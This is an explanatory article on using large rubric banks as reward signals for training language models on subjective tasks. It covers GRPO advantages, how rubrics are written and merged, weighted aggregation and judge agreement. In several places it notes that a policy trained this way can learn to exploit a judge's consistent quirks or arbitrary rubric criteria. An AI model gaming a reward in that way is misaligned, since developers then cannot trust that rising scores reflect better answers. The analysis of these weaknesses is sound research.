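# Large rubric banks as reward signals for training language models on subjective tasks

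## Why subjective tasks need a different reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model on tasks that have no answer key, such as stories, advice and conversation. People or other models write a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer should do. A judge, itself a language model, scores each answer against the rubric, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe training a model called Rubicon with more than 10,000 rubrics, by their account the largest collection at the time.

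### Prompt, rollouts, reward, update

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model writes fluently but is not much use as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a large pretrained model that had to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model produced "George W. Bush" but drifted within a paragraph to an international convention on plant varieties. Developers therefore train the model further, usually by giving it example answers to imitate and then using reinforcement learning.

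Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes several answers, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks each token partly by chance. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with higher rewards more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts. The policy learns only from the rewards for its own rollouts, so errors in the rewards lead to errors in the model's behavior.

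Most work on rubric rewards uses an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Older algorithms of the same family train a second network to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

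Suppose the policy writes four eulogies for the same person, and they receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Subtracting the mean, 0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.224, gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so the update raises the probability of the tokens in the last two eulogies and lowers it for the first two. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, commonly 20%, the update stops pushing it further in that direction.

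Now suppose all four earn 0.7. Each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, whether the eulogies were all superb or all dreadful. This happens often in practice. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for mathematics from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of prompts with only correct rollouts kept growing during training. The system discards prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and samples others in their place. The score on a mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50 with this change, the last of several.

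Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward, which matters more for subjective tasks such as writing eulogies than for algebra. Rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 produce the same four advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the hundredths are only noise in the scoring, that noise affects the policy as strongly as real differences in quality would. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, but Lambert points out that this weakens the signal from hard prompts where only one or two rollouts succeed.

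### What a program can check

The cleanest rewards are verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the model's output. In *DAPO*, a rollout earns 1 if its final answer is equivalent to the known one and −1 otherwise. A coding task can give a reward when the submitted code passes its tests. Verifiable rewards are behind much of the progress in mathematical reasoning and programming since 2024. Even in mathematics, keeping them reliable takes extra work. For *DAPO*, a language model rewrote problems so that each answer was a whole number. For example, if the original answer was $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the answer to the new problem was $a+b+c$.

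A program cannot check whether a eulogy is good. It can count the words and confirm that the dead person's name appears, but a lifeless text would pass both checks. There is no reference eulogy to match, and if someone wrote one, matching it would be the wrong goal. The problem is worse for interpretations of a poem, because two incompatible readings may both be good, and comparing answers with either one would penalize the other. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of creative writing, identifies this lack of ground truth as an obstacle to progress in the field.

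Subjective tasks are common. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite an estimate by Chatterji and colleagues that 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended writing. Even when a question has a right answer, people may not choose a response for its correctness. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to predict which answers people accepted on a mathematics question site. Programs that checked correctness scored at most 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Written criteria, such as whether the argument was brief and clear, scored about 0.65.

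### Preference models and bare scores

The older substitute for a program is a reward model trained on human preferences. People see two answers to a prompt and pick one. Developers then train a network to give each answer a number $r$, such that the probability of a person choosing answer A over answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind the original ChatGPT, uses this number as the reward. It is especially useful for subjective tasks because people don't have to explain their choices.

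*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) argues, however, that reward models trained on human preferences need large volumes of comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features, such as length, formatting and the habits of particular annotators. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, while a language model's judgment costs less than a cent. When the reward rises during training, a developer also cannot tell from it whether the model's eulogies have become more moving or only longer.

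A cheaper option is to ask a capable language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Bias is the worse problem here because reinforcement learning will teach the model to exploit a consistent quirk in the judge. Bare ratings are also coarse. If the judge gives four decent eulogies a 7 each, the ratings provide no signal, by the arithmetic above.

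Gunjal and colleagues measured how much a rubric adds to such a rating. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 health prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. With a bare 1 to 10 rating as the reward, the trained model scored 23.9%. When the judge was also given a rubric for each prompt, but still gave a single 1 to 10 rating, the model scored 35.9%. The score was 31.7% when the judge compared each rollout with a reference answer instead of using a rubric, and 32.0% when it used rubrics written without a reference answer. So most of the gain came from giving the judge something specific to compare the rollout with, whether a reference answer or a rubric. The comparison also somewhat favors rubrics, because HealthBench itself scores by rubric and health advice is more factual than, for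 example, a eulogy.

### Criterion, rubric, judge, bank

Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts to fill an exhibition on ancient mysteries. It has ten entries. Among them:

- the response includes exactly five distinct artifacts;
- each comes from a different culture and period;
- the response conveys a sense of intrigue that suits the exhibition;
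- the language stimulates curiosity.

Each entry is a criterion, a written requirement that an answer is scored against. The ten together are the rubric. Most rubrics also mark how much each criterion counts. This one uses one tag for strict rules and another for general principles, while others use numerical weights. The judge is the model that reads a rollout and decides how far it meets each criterion. An aggregation rule, in the simplest case a weighted sum, then combines the judge's scores into one reward. A rubric bank is a large stored collection of rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues observe that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

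The museum rubric also mixes objective and subjective criteria. One requires counting to five, which a program could nearly check. Another requires a sense of intrigue and is also tagged "hard rule", although readers may disagree about whether it is met.

### Is taste easier to check than to produce?

The method depends on the assumption that checking a candidate answer should be substantially easier than producing it, which Huang and colleagues adopt as a design principle. If the judge could not recognise a better eulogy than the policy usually writes, the policy could not learn to write better ones from the judge's scores.

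The assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one is plainly sound for some problems. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates a computational version, in which finding a solution takes far more work than confirming one, from a factual version, in which people recognise a name on a list more easily than they recall it. Taste fits neither very well, and checking can arguably even be harder than producing. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), producing an acceptable answer gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows, but checking still requires telling borderline cases apart. Eulogies seem to fit this pattern, since it is easy to produce a passable one but hard to say exactly what makes one passable.

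GRPO, however, needs only a rough ranking of a few rollouts from the same policy, not a cutoff for acceptable quality. Motwani and colleagues tested whether models can rank their own short stories. They defined generative ability as the expected quality of one story, and self-verification ability as the expected quality of the story a model picks from $N$ of its own. A gap exists if the second exceeds the first for some $N$. Two small open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, wrote several stories per prompt, compared every pair and kept the story with the most wins. The chosen stories beat single drafts more than half the time from $N=2$ upwards. The advantage grew with $N$ and was larger for the bigger model.

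That test used GPT-5.2, another language model, to measure quality, so it shows that small models agree with a large one about which of their stories are better, which is weaker evidence than agreement with readers. In the next step, the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on its own verdicts, and people preferred the result to the original in 70.5% of comparisons. That run used pairwise comparisons and introduced criteria one at a time. When the same researchers used a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the reward rose steadily but the win rate against the original model showed no consistent improvement, so a real gap does not guarantee that training with any given rubric will improve the model. *LitBench* reports that small and open models failed to accurately evaluate pairs of stories from Reddit, though some leading proprietary models of mid-2025 did about as well as judges trained for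 the purpose. These findings are compatible because a judge that is right only slightly more often than chance can still raise the average quality of what it selects.

Writing the rubric is a separate difficulty. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that applying a specification means judging something that already exists, while drafting one means generating it from scratch. The rubric method requires both, and drafting is harder. A model that can tell a good eulogy from a bad one may still leave out of its criteria the quality that made the difference.

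Spangher and colleagues have most directly measured how much written criteria miss about people's preferences. They gathered 2.8 million texts that people had already judged, through upvotes, prizes, editors' picks and acceptances, and trained two kinds of model to predict those judgments. The first kind received only each text's scores on written criteria and programmatic checks. The second also received the text itself, so it could pick up whatever the criteria missed. In creative writing and academic peer review, the criteria failed to capture 34–39% of the preference that the second kind could predict. Adding criteria, improving their wording and using stronger judges did not close the gap.

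The share of predictable preference that written criteria capture depends heavily on whose taste is being predicted. In fiction, they did as well as the full model for expert best-of lists but captured only 57% for stories rated by a crowd. They captured about 85% for jokes on Reddit, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

The criteria's omissions also followed a pattern. When both predictors ranked machine-written stories, the one restricted to criteria ranked stories higher for escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the fuller one for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. A policy trained on such criteria would presumably drift towards payoff and away from subtext, but Spangher and colleagues left that training run to future work. On present evidence, the assumption holds for taste in a limited form. Models can often pick the better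 of two drafts, and a written list captures much of what makes it better, though it misses a good deal for popular fiction.

### From constitutions to rubric banks

Rubrics come from educational measurement, where teachers use them to mark essays consistently. The path to using them in model training began with Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. As Lambert describes it, a model compared two answers using a written principle, and its choices replaced human labels in training a preference model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reports that in 2024 Mu and colleagues at OpenAI introduced rule-based rewards for safety training, in which written rules supplied the reward directly. In 2025, three works extended the idea beyond safety. HealthBench gave each health conversation its own criteria for testing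 models, Gunjal and colleagues used similar criteria as a training reward for medicine and science, and Huang and colleagues applied the approach to creative and emotional tasks with a bank of over 10,000 rubrics. By 2026 the method had spread widely enough for surveys to appear. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers systems that write and revise their own rubrics, and Shan and Shao list versions for research agents, images and audio. The method had also become cheap to try. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a general framework for rubric scoring, reports a small 50-step training run in which the judge cost about $12.

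## What a rubric bank contains and how it is written

### Dimensions, tiers and weights

For Rubicon, Huang and colleagues define a rubric as a set of $K$ dimensions, $R = \{r_1, r_2, \dots, r_K\}$. Each dimension has three parts:

- a description of the quality that the judge should assess;
- an ordered list of score tiers, each with its own number of points;
- a weight.

A rubric for eulogies could have a dimension for how well the speech fits the person who died. Its tiers might run from 1 point for a speech that would suit anybody to 5 points for one full of details that only friends would know. A word limit can also be a dimension, with only two tiers, met and not met.

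Several other projects use no tiers. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, write each criterion as a yes-or-no question and label it essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake the answer should avoid). In their medical rubrics, 31% of the criteria are essential, 34% important, 22% optional and 13% pitfalls. A yes or no carries less information than a score out of five, so such a rubric needs more criteria to distinguish a good eulogy from a very good one.

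Rubicon's rubrics also differ in scope. Some apply to a whole dataset, some to one type of task, and some to a single prompt. A team needs only a few dataset-wide rubrics, so it can refine them by hand, but they cannot mention anything particular to one prompt. A rubric for a single prompt can, for example, require a eulogy to mention the dead woman's allotment, but then each new prompt needs its own rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that one fixed list of generic criteria for all their medical and science prompts did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. They attribute this to the generic list missing what each question required.

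Human experts wrote some of Rubicon's rubrics, language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-30B-A3B) wrote others, and people and models produced still others by revising each other's drafts. Qwen3-30B-A3B is also the model that Huang and colleagues went on to train. They ran a separate training comparison for each set of rubrics before adding it to the pipeline, and concluded that no single way of writing rubrics works everywhere. They wrote the rubrics first and then found or generated prompts to suit them, whereas the other projects in this section mostly start with prompts and have a model write a rubric for each.

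### A soft rubric and a hard rubric

A soft rubric needs a judge to read the answer, whereas program code can check a hard one. Huang and colleagues print an example of each. The soft rubric, for creative and empathetic answers, has three dimensions:

- relational efficacy: whether the answer makes a genuine connection with the user, in a believable voice and with attention to how the user feels;
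- intellectual contribution: whether it offers an insight or a new way of seeing the matter;
- compositional excellence: whether it is coherent, well phrased and rhetorically effective.

The judge's general instructions are to treat substance and style as inseparable and to mark down any answer that does not adapt to the user's circumstances. The judge returns a reason and a score for each dimension.

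The printed rubric is very abstract. It has no weights and does not describe what earns a high or middling score, although the formal definition requires both. The judge therefore has to supply most of the standard. A variant for a plain narrative style is more concrete because it lists indicators, such as short sentences and physical detail, under each dimension.

The hard rubric is a Python function that takes a text and returns points. Simplified, it works like this:

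```python
def score(text):
    if number_of_passages(text) != 1:
        return 0
    points = 0
    if occurrences(text, "education") >= 1:
        points = points + 1
    return points
```

The function returns one point if the text is a single passage containing the word "education", and zero otherwise. Such a check takes almost no compute and always gives the same text the same score.

The two kinds were developed differently. For creativity and empathy, domain experts chose the dimensions before anyone looked at data. Annotators then searched the source corpus for seed examples that showed those qualities. All of Rubicon's data came from this corpus, a proprietary collection of more than 900,000 items, including forum questions, examinations and conversations. The team combined the seed examples with prewritten instructions to generate new tasks, and paired these tasks with the experts'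 rubrics.

For the hard rubrics, the team started with a varied set of liberal-arts texts annotated for style, tone and audience. A language model used these annotated texts to generate thousands of rubrics, each with a writing instruction and a Python function that checks whether a text follows it. The team then removed functions with invalid code and constraints of unsuitable complexity.

A few expert judgments about empathy can apply to many prompts, while each generated hard rubric comes with its own small task. Huang and colleagues do not say how many of the 10,000 rubrics are of each kind. If the total includes the thousands of generated functions, as seems likely, a good part of the bank concerns word counts and required words, and the total is a poor measure of how much human taste the bank records.

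One rubric can also mix criteria checked by code with criteria graded by a judge. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks a small arithmetic question about software packages and adds three formal requirements: at least five placeholders in square brackets, at least two uses of the letter g, and no commas. Code checks the formal requirements, and a judge decides whether the response addresses the question. Each of the four criteria is worth 10 points, so a response that met the formal requirements but ignored the question would get 30 points out of 40.

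### Criteria from a reference answer

A model can write criteria from an existing good answer. Gunjal and colleagues gave a model each prompt with its reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria that a judge could check without outside knowledge. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini wrote the science ones.

One prompt describes a patient with severe acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents and recommends giving only about 150 at first. The resulting rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones require the right formula and the recommendation of about 150, and a less important one requires an explanation of why the correction is only partial. A judge with no medical training could apply this rubric because the criteria contain the answer.

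The method depends on how much information the reference answer contains. One question asks how well boric acid dissolves in two liquids, and its reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol as the better solvent. The model still wrote seven criteria, only one of which restates that sentence. Another requires the answer to explain the effect of "immulcifiers", a word from the question that is presumably a garbled form of "emulsifiers". A policy trained on this rubric would be rewarded for explaining a substance that does not exist.

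For subjective tasks, a rubric drawn too closely from one reference answer can penalise other good answers. Li and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the model to treat the reference as context and not as something to copy.

### RubricHub's three stages

Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, published RubricHub in January 2026. They collected about 110,000 prompts from existing datasets in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat, and built a pipeline that automatically generates a rubric for each prompt.

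The pipeline starts by generating draft rubrics. If a model sees only the prompt, Li and colleagues argue, its criteria become generic or lose touch with what real answers look like. So the model also sees a reference response, together with a list of principles for good rubrics. Among them:

- three or more graders should arrive at consistent scores;
- each criterion should check one thing and not overlap with the others;
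- the wording should avoid vague terms such as "good";
- the rubric as a whole should separate better responses from worse ones.

The model writes between 3 and 25 criteria. Each gets a short title, a description of at most 40 words and a weight from 0 to 10.

Any single model has blind spots and preferences, so several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, draft rubrics for the same prompt. Another model call then combines the drafts, with instructions to merge two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing. For example, it can merge "check that the power is on" with "verify that the device has power", but it keeps spelling and grammar separate. If two merged criteria have different weights, the result keeps the higher weight.

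This caution leaves near-duplicates in the rubrics. In one published sample, a patient asks why a foot turns red when lowered to the floor after ankle surgery. The rubric has 30 criteria, more than the principles allow. Three of them, worth 28 of the 228 points, reward much the same explanation, that gravity makes blood collect in the foot. Two more reward a list of warning signs. How much an idea counts toward the score therefore depends partly on how many drafts included it. That number could be a sensible measure of importance, but its effect on the score is a side effect of the merging rule.

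The last stage, difficulty evolution, deals with saturation. A merged rubric may separate poor responses from good ones but still give all the best ones nearly full marks. Li and colleagues therefore give a model the existing rubric and two high-scoring responses, and have it write stricter criteria that ideally the better response meets and the other fails. In their example, a criterion that code be correct becomes a criterion that it handle an edge case in linear time. The final rubric combines the old and new criteria.

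In the published samples, many of the strictest criteria are about form. The ankle rubric ends by requiring the exact phrase "dependent rubor", a disclaimer that includes "I am an AI assistant", bold headings in a numbered list, and a section called "What to Expect Next". In a writing sample, a social enterprise asks for a course description with a list of activities and a list of outcomes, and the rubric ends by requiring exactly seven activities and exactly five outcomes, with bold labels in a set order and a full stop after each outcome, none of which the client requested. Judging by their wording and position, the last five criteria of each rubric came from difficulty evolution. They account for 18% of the points in the ankle rubric and 24% in the writing rubric.

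Criteria like these distinguish two responses because one happened to have the feature, but the feature did not necessarily make that response better. As evidence that their rubrics discriminate well, Li and colleagues report that even a strong model, Qwen3-235B, earns only about 0.6 of the available points on average. But a good answer would also lose points if the criteria were arbitrary and the model had no way to guess them.

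The ablation gives more direct evidence. Li and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on rubrics from increasingly complete versions of the pipeline and tested it on HealthBench and on LLMEval-Med, a clinical benchmark validated by physicians.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With a reference response and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
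| With merging across models as well | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With difficulty evolution as well | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every stage helped on both tests. On HealthBench the gains were 2.9, 1.2 and 1.2 points. The model scored 22.8 before any of this training and gained 43 points in all, 38 of them from the rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote without help. The refinements are worth having but add much less. Li and colleagues give no error margins for the table, and a difference of 1.2 points could be partly chance. Merging and evolution also tend to make rubrics longer, so the gain may come from more criteria rather than better ones. Both tests are medical, and no comparable ablation exists for the writing prompts, where a required number of bullet points would seem most out of place.

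A second comparison showed a bigger difference. When Li and colleagues kept Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts but replaced the rubrics with their own, the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. Much stronger models wrote the newer rubrics, so we cannot attribute the whole gain to the pipeline.

### Criteria from pairs of better and worse answers

Difficulty evolution adds a few criteria by comparing two responses. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, uses such comparisons to write the whole rubric, a method called contrastive rubric generation. A model is given a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and writes criteria that explain the preference.

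In one example, the prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." Both are negative sentences, so a rubric written from the prompt alone might accept either. Comparing the two answers shows what is wrong with the rejected one, and the rubric therefore requires the answer to keep the original meaning while negating it and to preserve the sentence's structure.

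Liu and colleagues sort criteria into hard rules, which the prompt states explicitly, and principles, which describe more general qualities of a strong answer. Code cannot check every hard rule. If a prompt asks for a vivid character sketch in fewer than two paragraphs, the hard rules include both the paragraph limit and strong imagery, because the prompt asks for both.

Many of the preferences come from ratings in public datasets. For the instruction-following prompts, an answer counts as preferred if it passes every programmatic check. For science and medicine, Liu and colleagues had several open models answer each question and used two existing reward models to pick the best and worst answers. The science and medicine rubrics therefore describe what those reward models score highly, including any bias toward length or formatting.

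A filter then removes rubrics that fail to explain the preference. The model that wrote the rubric uses it to judge the same pair again, and the rubric stays only if the verdict matches the original label. This catches vague and confused rubrics, but it is a weaker test of whether the criteria are right. The model knew the preferred answer when it wrote them, so a criterion that describes an incidental feature of that answer would pass. A stronger test would apply each rubric to answers the model had not seen when writing it.

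The remaining collection covers about 35,700 prompts. Liu and colleagues used it to train a smaller model that writes a rubric from a prompt alone, so new prompts no longer need a pair of answers.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, take one of the two answers from the policy itself and the other from a stronger teacher model. A generator then works through four steps:

1. It turns the explicit demands of the prompt into critical criteria, with a weight of 3.
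2. It looks for content that the teacher's answer has and the policy's answer lacks.
3. It notes what the two answers share.
4. It splits broad criteria into parts that a judge can check one at a time.

The criteria then focus on what this particular policy does not yet do. When Zhang and colleagues wrote rubrics from the teacher's answer alone, the trained model's score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a test based on pairwise comparisons, fell from 76.5 to 71.1. On the creative-writing prompts it fell from 58.9 to 53.9. Because the rest of the set-up stayed the same, this is unusually direct evidence for contrasting the two answers, including in creative writing. However, the method assumes that whatever the teacher's answer adds is an improvement, and the rubrics stay fixed during training while the policy's weaknesses change.

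Zhang and colleagues also distinguish constitutive criteria, which state what the response must contain, from presupposing criteria, which rely on the judge's own knowledge. A constitutive criterion might require the response to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, so the judge only has to check whether that explanation is there. A presupposing criterion might require a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands, so the judge has to know the science. Zhang and colleagues aim for constitutive criteria wherever they can. By this standard, nearly all of Rubicon's soft rubric is presupposing, since a judge can apply a criterion such as "profound insight" only if it can already recognise such insight.

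Constitutive criteria require a prompt with a fairly definite answer, and many real prompts are too open for that, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite them. One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A simple rewrite asked for the upper limit in the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline. Its rubric required that figure and that attribution, and all four sample answers failed all six criteria, so none of the criteria distinguished between them. The researchers preferred a version in which a sports-medicine consultant examines a powerlifter with a high reading. Of the 13 criteria in that version's rubric, 10 distinguished between the answers.

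This second version started from key points in the teachers' answers, which kept the new question answerable but also turned an open question into a case with a few expected findings. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for advice. A rewriter has much less to work from when the request is for a story, because the key points of one good story don't show what another should contain.

### Criteria from the writing request itself

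*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu et al., 2026) generates rubrics from the writing request alone, based on what it implies about genre, audience and purpose. This requires neither a reference answer nor a pair of responses.

A model first proposes 15 to 20 dimensions and gives a reason for each. At least half of the dimensions must concern the specific request. The model then selects and merges from the full list to leave 5 to 8, so that no quality counts twice. Finally, in a separate call for each dimension, it writes 5 to 8 score bands, from clear failure to full satisfaction. Each band covers two consecutive scores and describes evidence that a reader could point to. For example, neighbouring bands for argument quality might differ in whether the evidence supports the conclusion or whether the writer explains the connection.

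These rubrics are close to Rubicon's formal definition, including its tiers, and they avoid two faults of RubricHub's samples. Merging is based on meaning, so near-duplicates should be rarer, and the rubrics are written without a reference response, so they can't copy its accidental features. Dimensions are weighted indirectly. The reward is the total score divided by the maximum, so a dimension with eight bands counts for about 1.6 times as much as one with five. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that weights follow the maximum scores, but the model that writes the bands is not told to give important dimensions more of them.

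Working from the request alone makes the whole process depend on one model's standard of good writing. Qwen3-32B expanded an existing set of 6,000 prompts to 19,000, wrote all the rubrics, produced the example answers and scored the rollouts. If it overlooks subtext in fiction, for example, no later step is likely to correct the omission. Zhao and colleagues also put the rubric in the policy's prompt, so the policy has the criteria before it starts writing. Their trained models did well on writing benchmarks, but this arrangement makes it harder to tell how much the policy absorbed and how much it was following a checklist.

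### Rubrics, prompts and criteria are different units

The published sizes of these banks are not directly comparable because the projects count different things. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled Rubric-Mix-10k from five public sources, including HealthBench, RubricHub and Gunjal and colleagues' data. It has 8,600 training prompts and 110,606 criteria, whereas RubricHub's similar figure of 110,000 counts whole rubrics. The table lists the units separately.

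| Bank | Rubrics or prompts | Criteria per prompt | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubicon (Huang and colleagues) | over 10,000 rubrics, about 5,000 training samples | no average given | model weights |
| Rubrics as Rewards (Gunjal and colleagues) | 20,166 medical and 20,625 science prompts | 7.5 | both datasets |
| RubricHub (Li and colleagues) | about 110,000 prompt–rubric pairs | over 30 in writing and medicine | code and dataset |
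| Rubric-Mix-10k (Wang and colleagues) | 8,600 training prompts | 12.9 | code and data |
| OpenRubrics (Liu and colleagues) | about 35,700 prompts | no average given | model weights and datasets |
| Writer-R1 (Zhao and colleagues) | 19,000 prompts | 5 to 8 dimensions with score bands | code |
| QUBRIC (Zhang and colleagues) | 8,000 prompts for instruction following | no average given | prompts and code |

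Counting criteria instead of rubrics changes how the banks compare in size. Gunjal and colleagues' counts by type add up to about 155,000 criteria in medicine and 150,000 in science, or 7.7 and 7.3 per prompt. Medicine and writing make up 43% of RubricHub, and at 30 criteria per prompt, those two domains alone would contain about 1.4 million. Rubicon's total is unknown, but its printed soft rubric has three dimensions and its printed hard rubric awards a single point, so its 10,000 rubrics might contain only a few tens of thousands of criteria. RubricHub had about eleven times as many rubrics as Rubicon's bank, which had appeared only five months earlier.

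A count of criteria can mislead as well. Thirty overlapping yes-or-no checks may hold less information than seven dimensions with careful score bands. Averages also hide large differences between kinds of task. In Rubric-Mix-10k, role-play prompts have 26.5 criteria on average, while instruction-following prompts have 3.6. Adding the sizes of the banks together would count some material more than once, because the banks overlap. Some of RubricHub's science prompts come from Gunjal and colleagues, and Rubric-Mix-10k includes material from both.

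Rubric banks contain less material for subjective tasks than their totals suggest. Gunjal and colleagues cover only medicine and science. Writing accounts for 15.9% of RubricHub, or about 17,500 prompts, and chat for another 9%, although the published chat sample is a multiple-choice question about drawing cards. In Rubric-Mix-10k, writing and role-play together make up 2,400 of the 8,600 training prompts.

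The claims outsiders can test also depend on what each project released. Anyone can inspect Gunjal and colleagues' criteria or train a different model on them, and Wang and colleagues could build on RubricHub because its rubrics are public. For Rubicon, Huang and colleagues released the trained model and printed four sample rubrics, but their paper doesn't link to the bank. Other researchers can measure how well the model writes, but they cannot count the 10,000 rubrics, see how many are soft, or repeat the training with half of them removed.

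## From a judge's verdicts to a single reward

A rubric produces several verdicts on each rollout, but reinforcement learning needs one number. An aggregation rule turns the verdicts into that number. Changing this rule alone can make the trained model considerably better or worse, but most research on rubrics concerns the wording of the criteria.

### One eulogy, four verdicts

Suppose a woman sends notes about her late mother and asks for a eulogy. The rubric has four criteria:

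- every fact about the mother comes from the notes (weight 5);
- the speech retells one specific memory (weight 3);
- it takes under four minutes to read aloud (weight 2);
- it ends by addressing the mourners (weight 2).

The policy writes eulogy A, which retells a memory well, stays within the time limit and ends as it should, but describes a naval career the mother never had.

Li and colleagues send the judge a separate request for each criterion. The request contains the conversation, the criterion and about a page of instructions. The judge returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them. Examples after "such as" don't count as parts, so an answer that mentions cramps can pass a criterion about side effects such as nausea and constipation. For the third criterion, a program could estimate the reading time from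 the word count.

The reward is then the normalised weighted sum

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Eulogy A misses the first criterion and meets the other three, so its reward is $(3+2+2)/12 = 7/12$, or about 0.58. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria the rubric has.

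GRPO compares this reward with those of the other rollouts for the same prompt. If every rollout gets the same verdict on a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to each reward and cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that this happened for 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and the policy, so far fewer criteria affect the comparison than the rubric lists.

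Mistakes are harder to score than merits. If a criterion describes a fault and has a negative weight, the judge has to answer "true" when the response has that fault. Li and colleagues explain this to the judge with several examples, such as giving a concise answer "false" on the criterion "Is overly verbose". Their trained model still scored lower on HealthBench with negative criteria included (63.2) than with positive criteria only (66.2), so they dropped the negative ones. They attribute the lower score to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria.

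Gunjal and colleagues instead say that they word pitfalls positively, so that an answer earns points by avoiding the mistake. But the pitfall in their printed rubric on sodium bicarbonate describes the mistake itself, that the response does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection. If a judge answered this literally with "yes" and the weighted sum added points for it, the policy would be rewarded for leaving out a safety warning.

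### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores

Rubicon's judge gives a score from 1 to 5 on each dimension of the style rubric printed in the paper. Li and colleagues use yes-or-no verdicts because they think these make it clearer what earned the reward and keep training more stable. A graded score carries more information, but the judge is less likely to get it exactly right.

*Autorubric* compares a judge's verdicts with reference labels on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the reference grade only 38–58% of the time but came within one step 85–93% of the time. Its rank correlation with the reference grades, which is more relevant to GRPO than exact agreement, was 0.70 to 0.79. The test has only one yes-or-no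 criterion, and *Autorubric* warns against concluding that one type of criterion is more reliable in general.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies models trained to give medical advice, compared scoring the same few broad dimensions yes or no with scoring them on four levels, and found almost no difference. The resulting models scored 36.8 and 36.3 on a test of how appropriate their advice was, and results varied by about two points between repeated runs. However, when the researchers reduced the whole rubric to one yes-or-no verdict, the responses within about two thirds of the groups all received the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal. A rubric with many yes-or-no criteria avoids this problem because its total score is already graded.

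### How often the judge is right

The percentage of matching verdicts overstates a judge's reliability, because two raters who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If a person and a judge each mark 80% of criteria as met, they will agree on 68% by chance. Actual agreement of 87% then gives a kappa of only 0.59.

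Li and colleagues compared model judges' verdicts with human judgments on 940 criteria. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached a kappa of 0.58. Judges with 30, 120 and 235 billion parameters reached 0.74 to 0.80, so agreement improved little beyond 30 billion parameters. They also trained the same 14-billion-parameter policy with four different judges.

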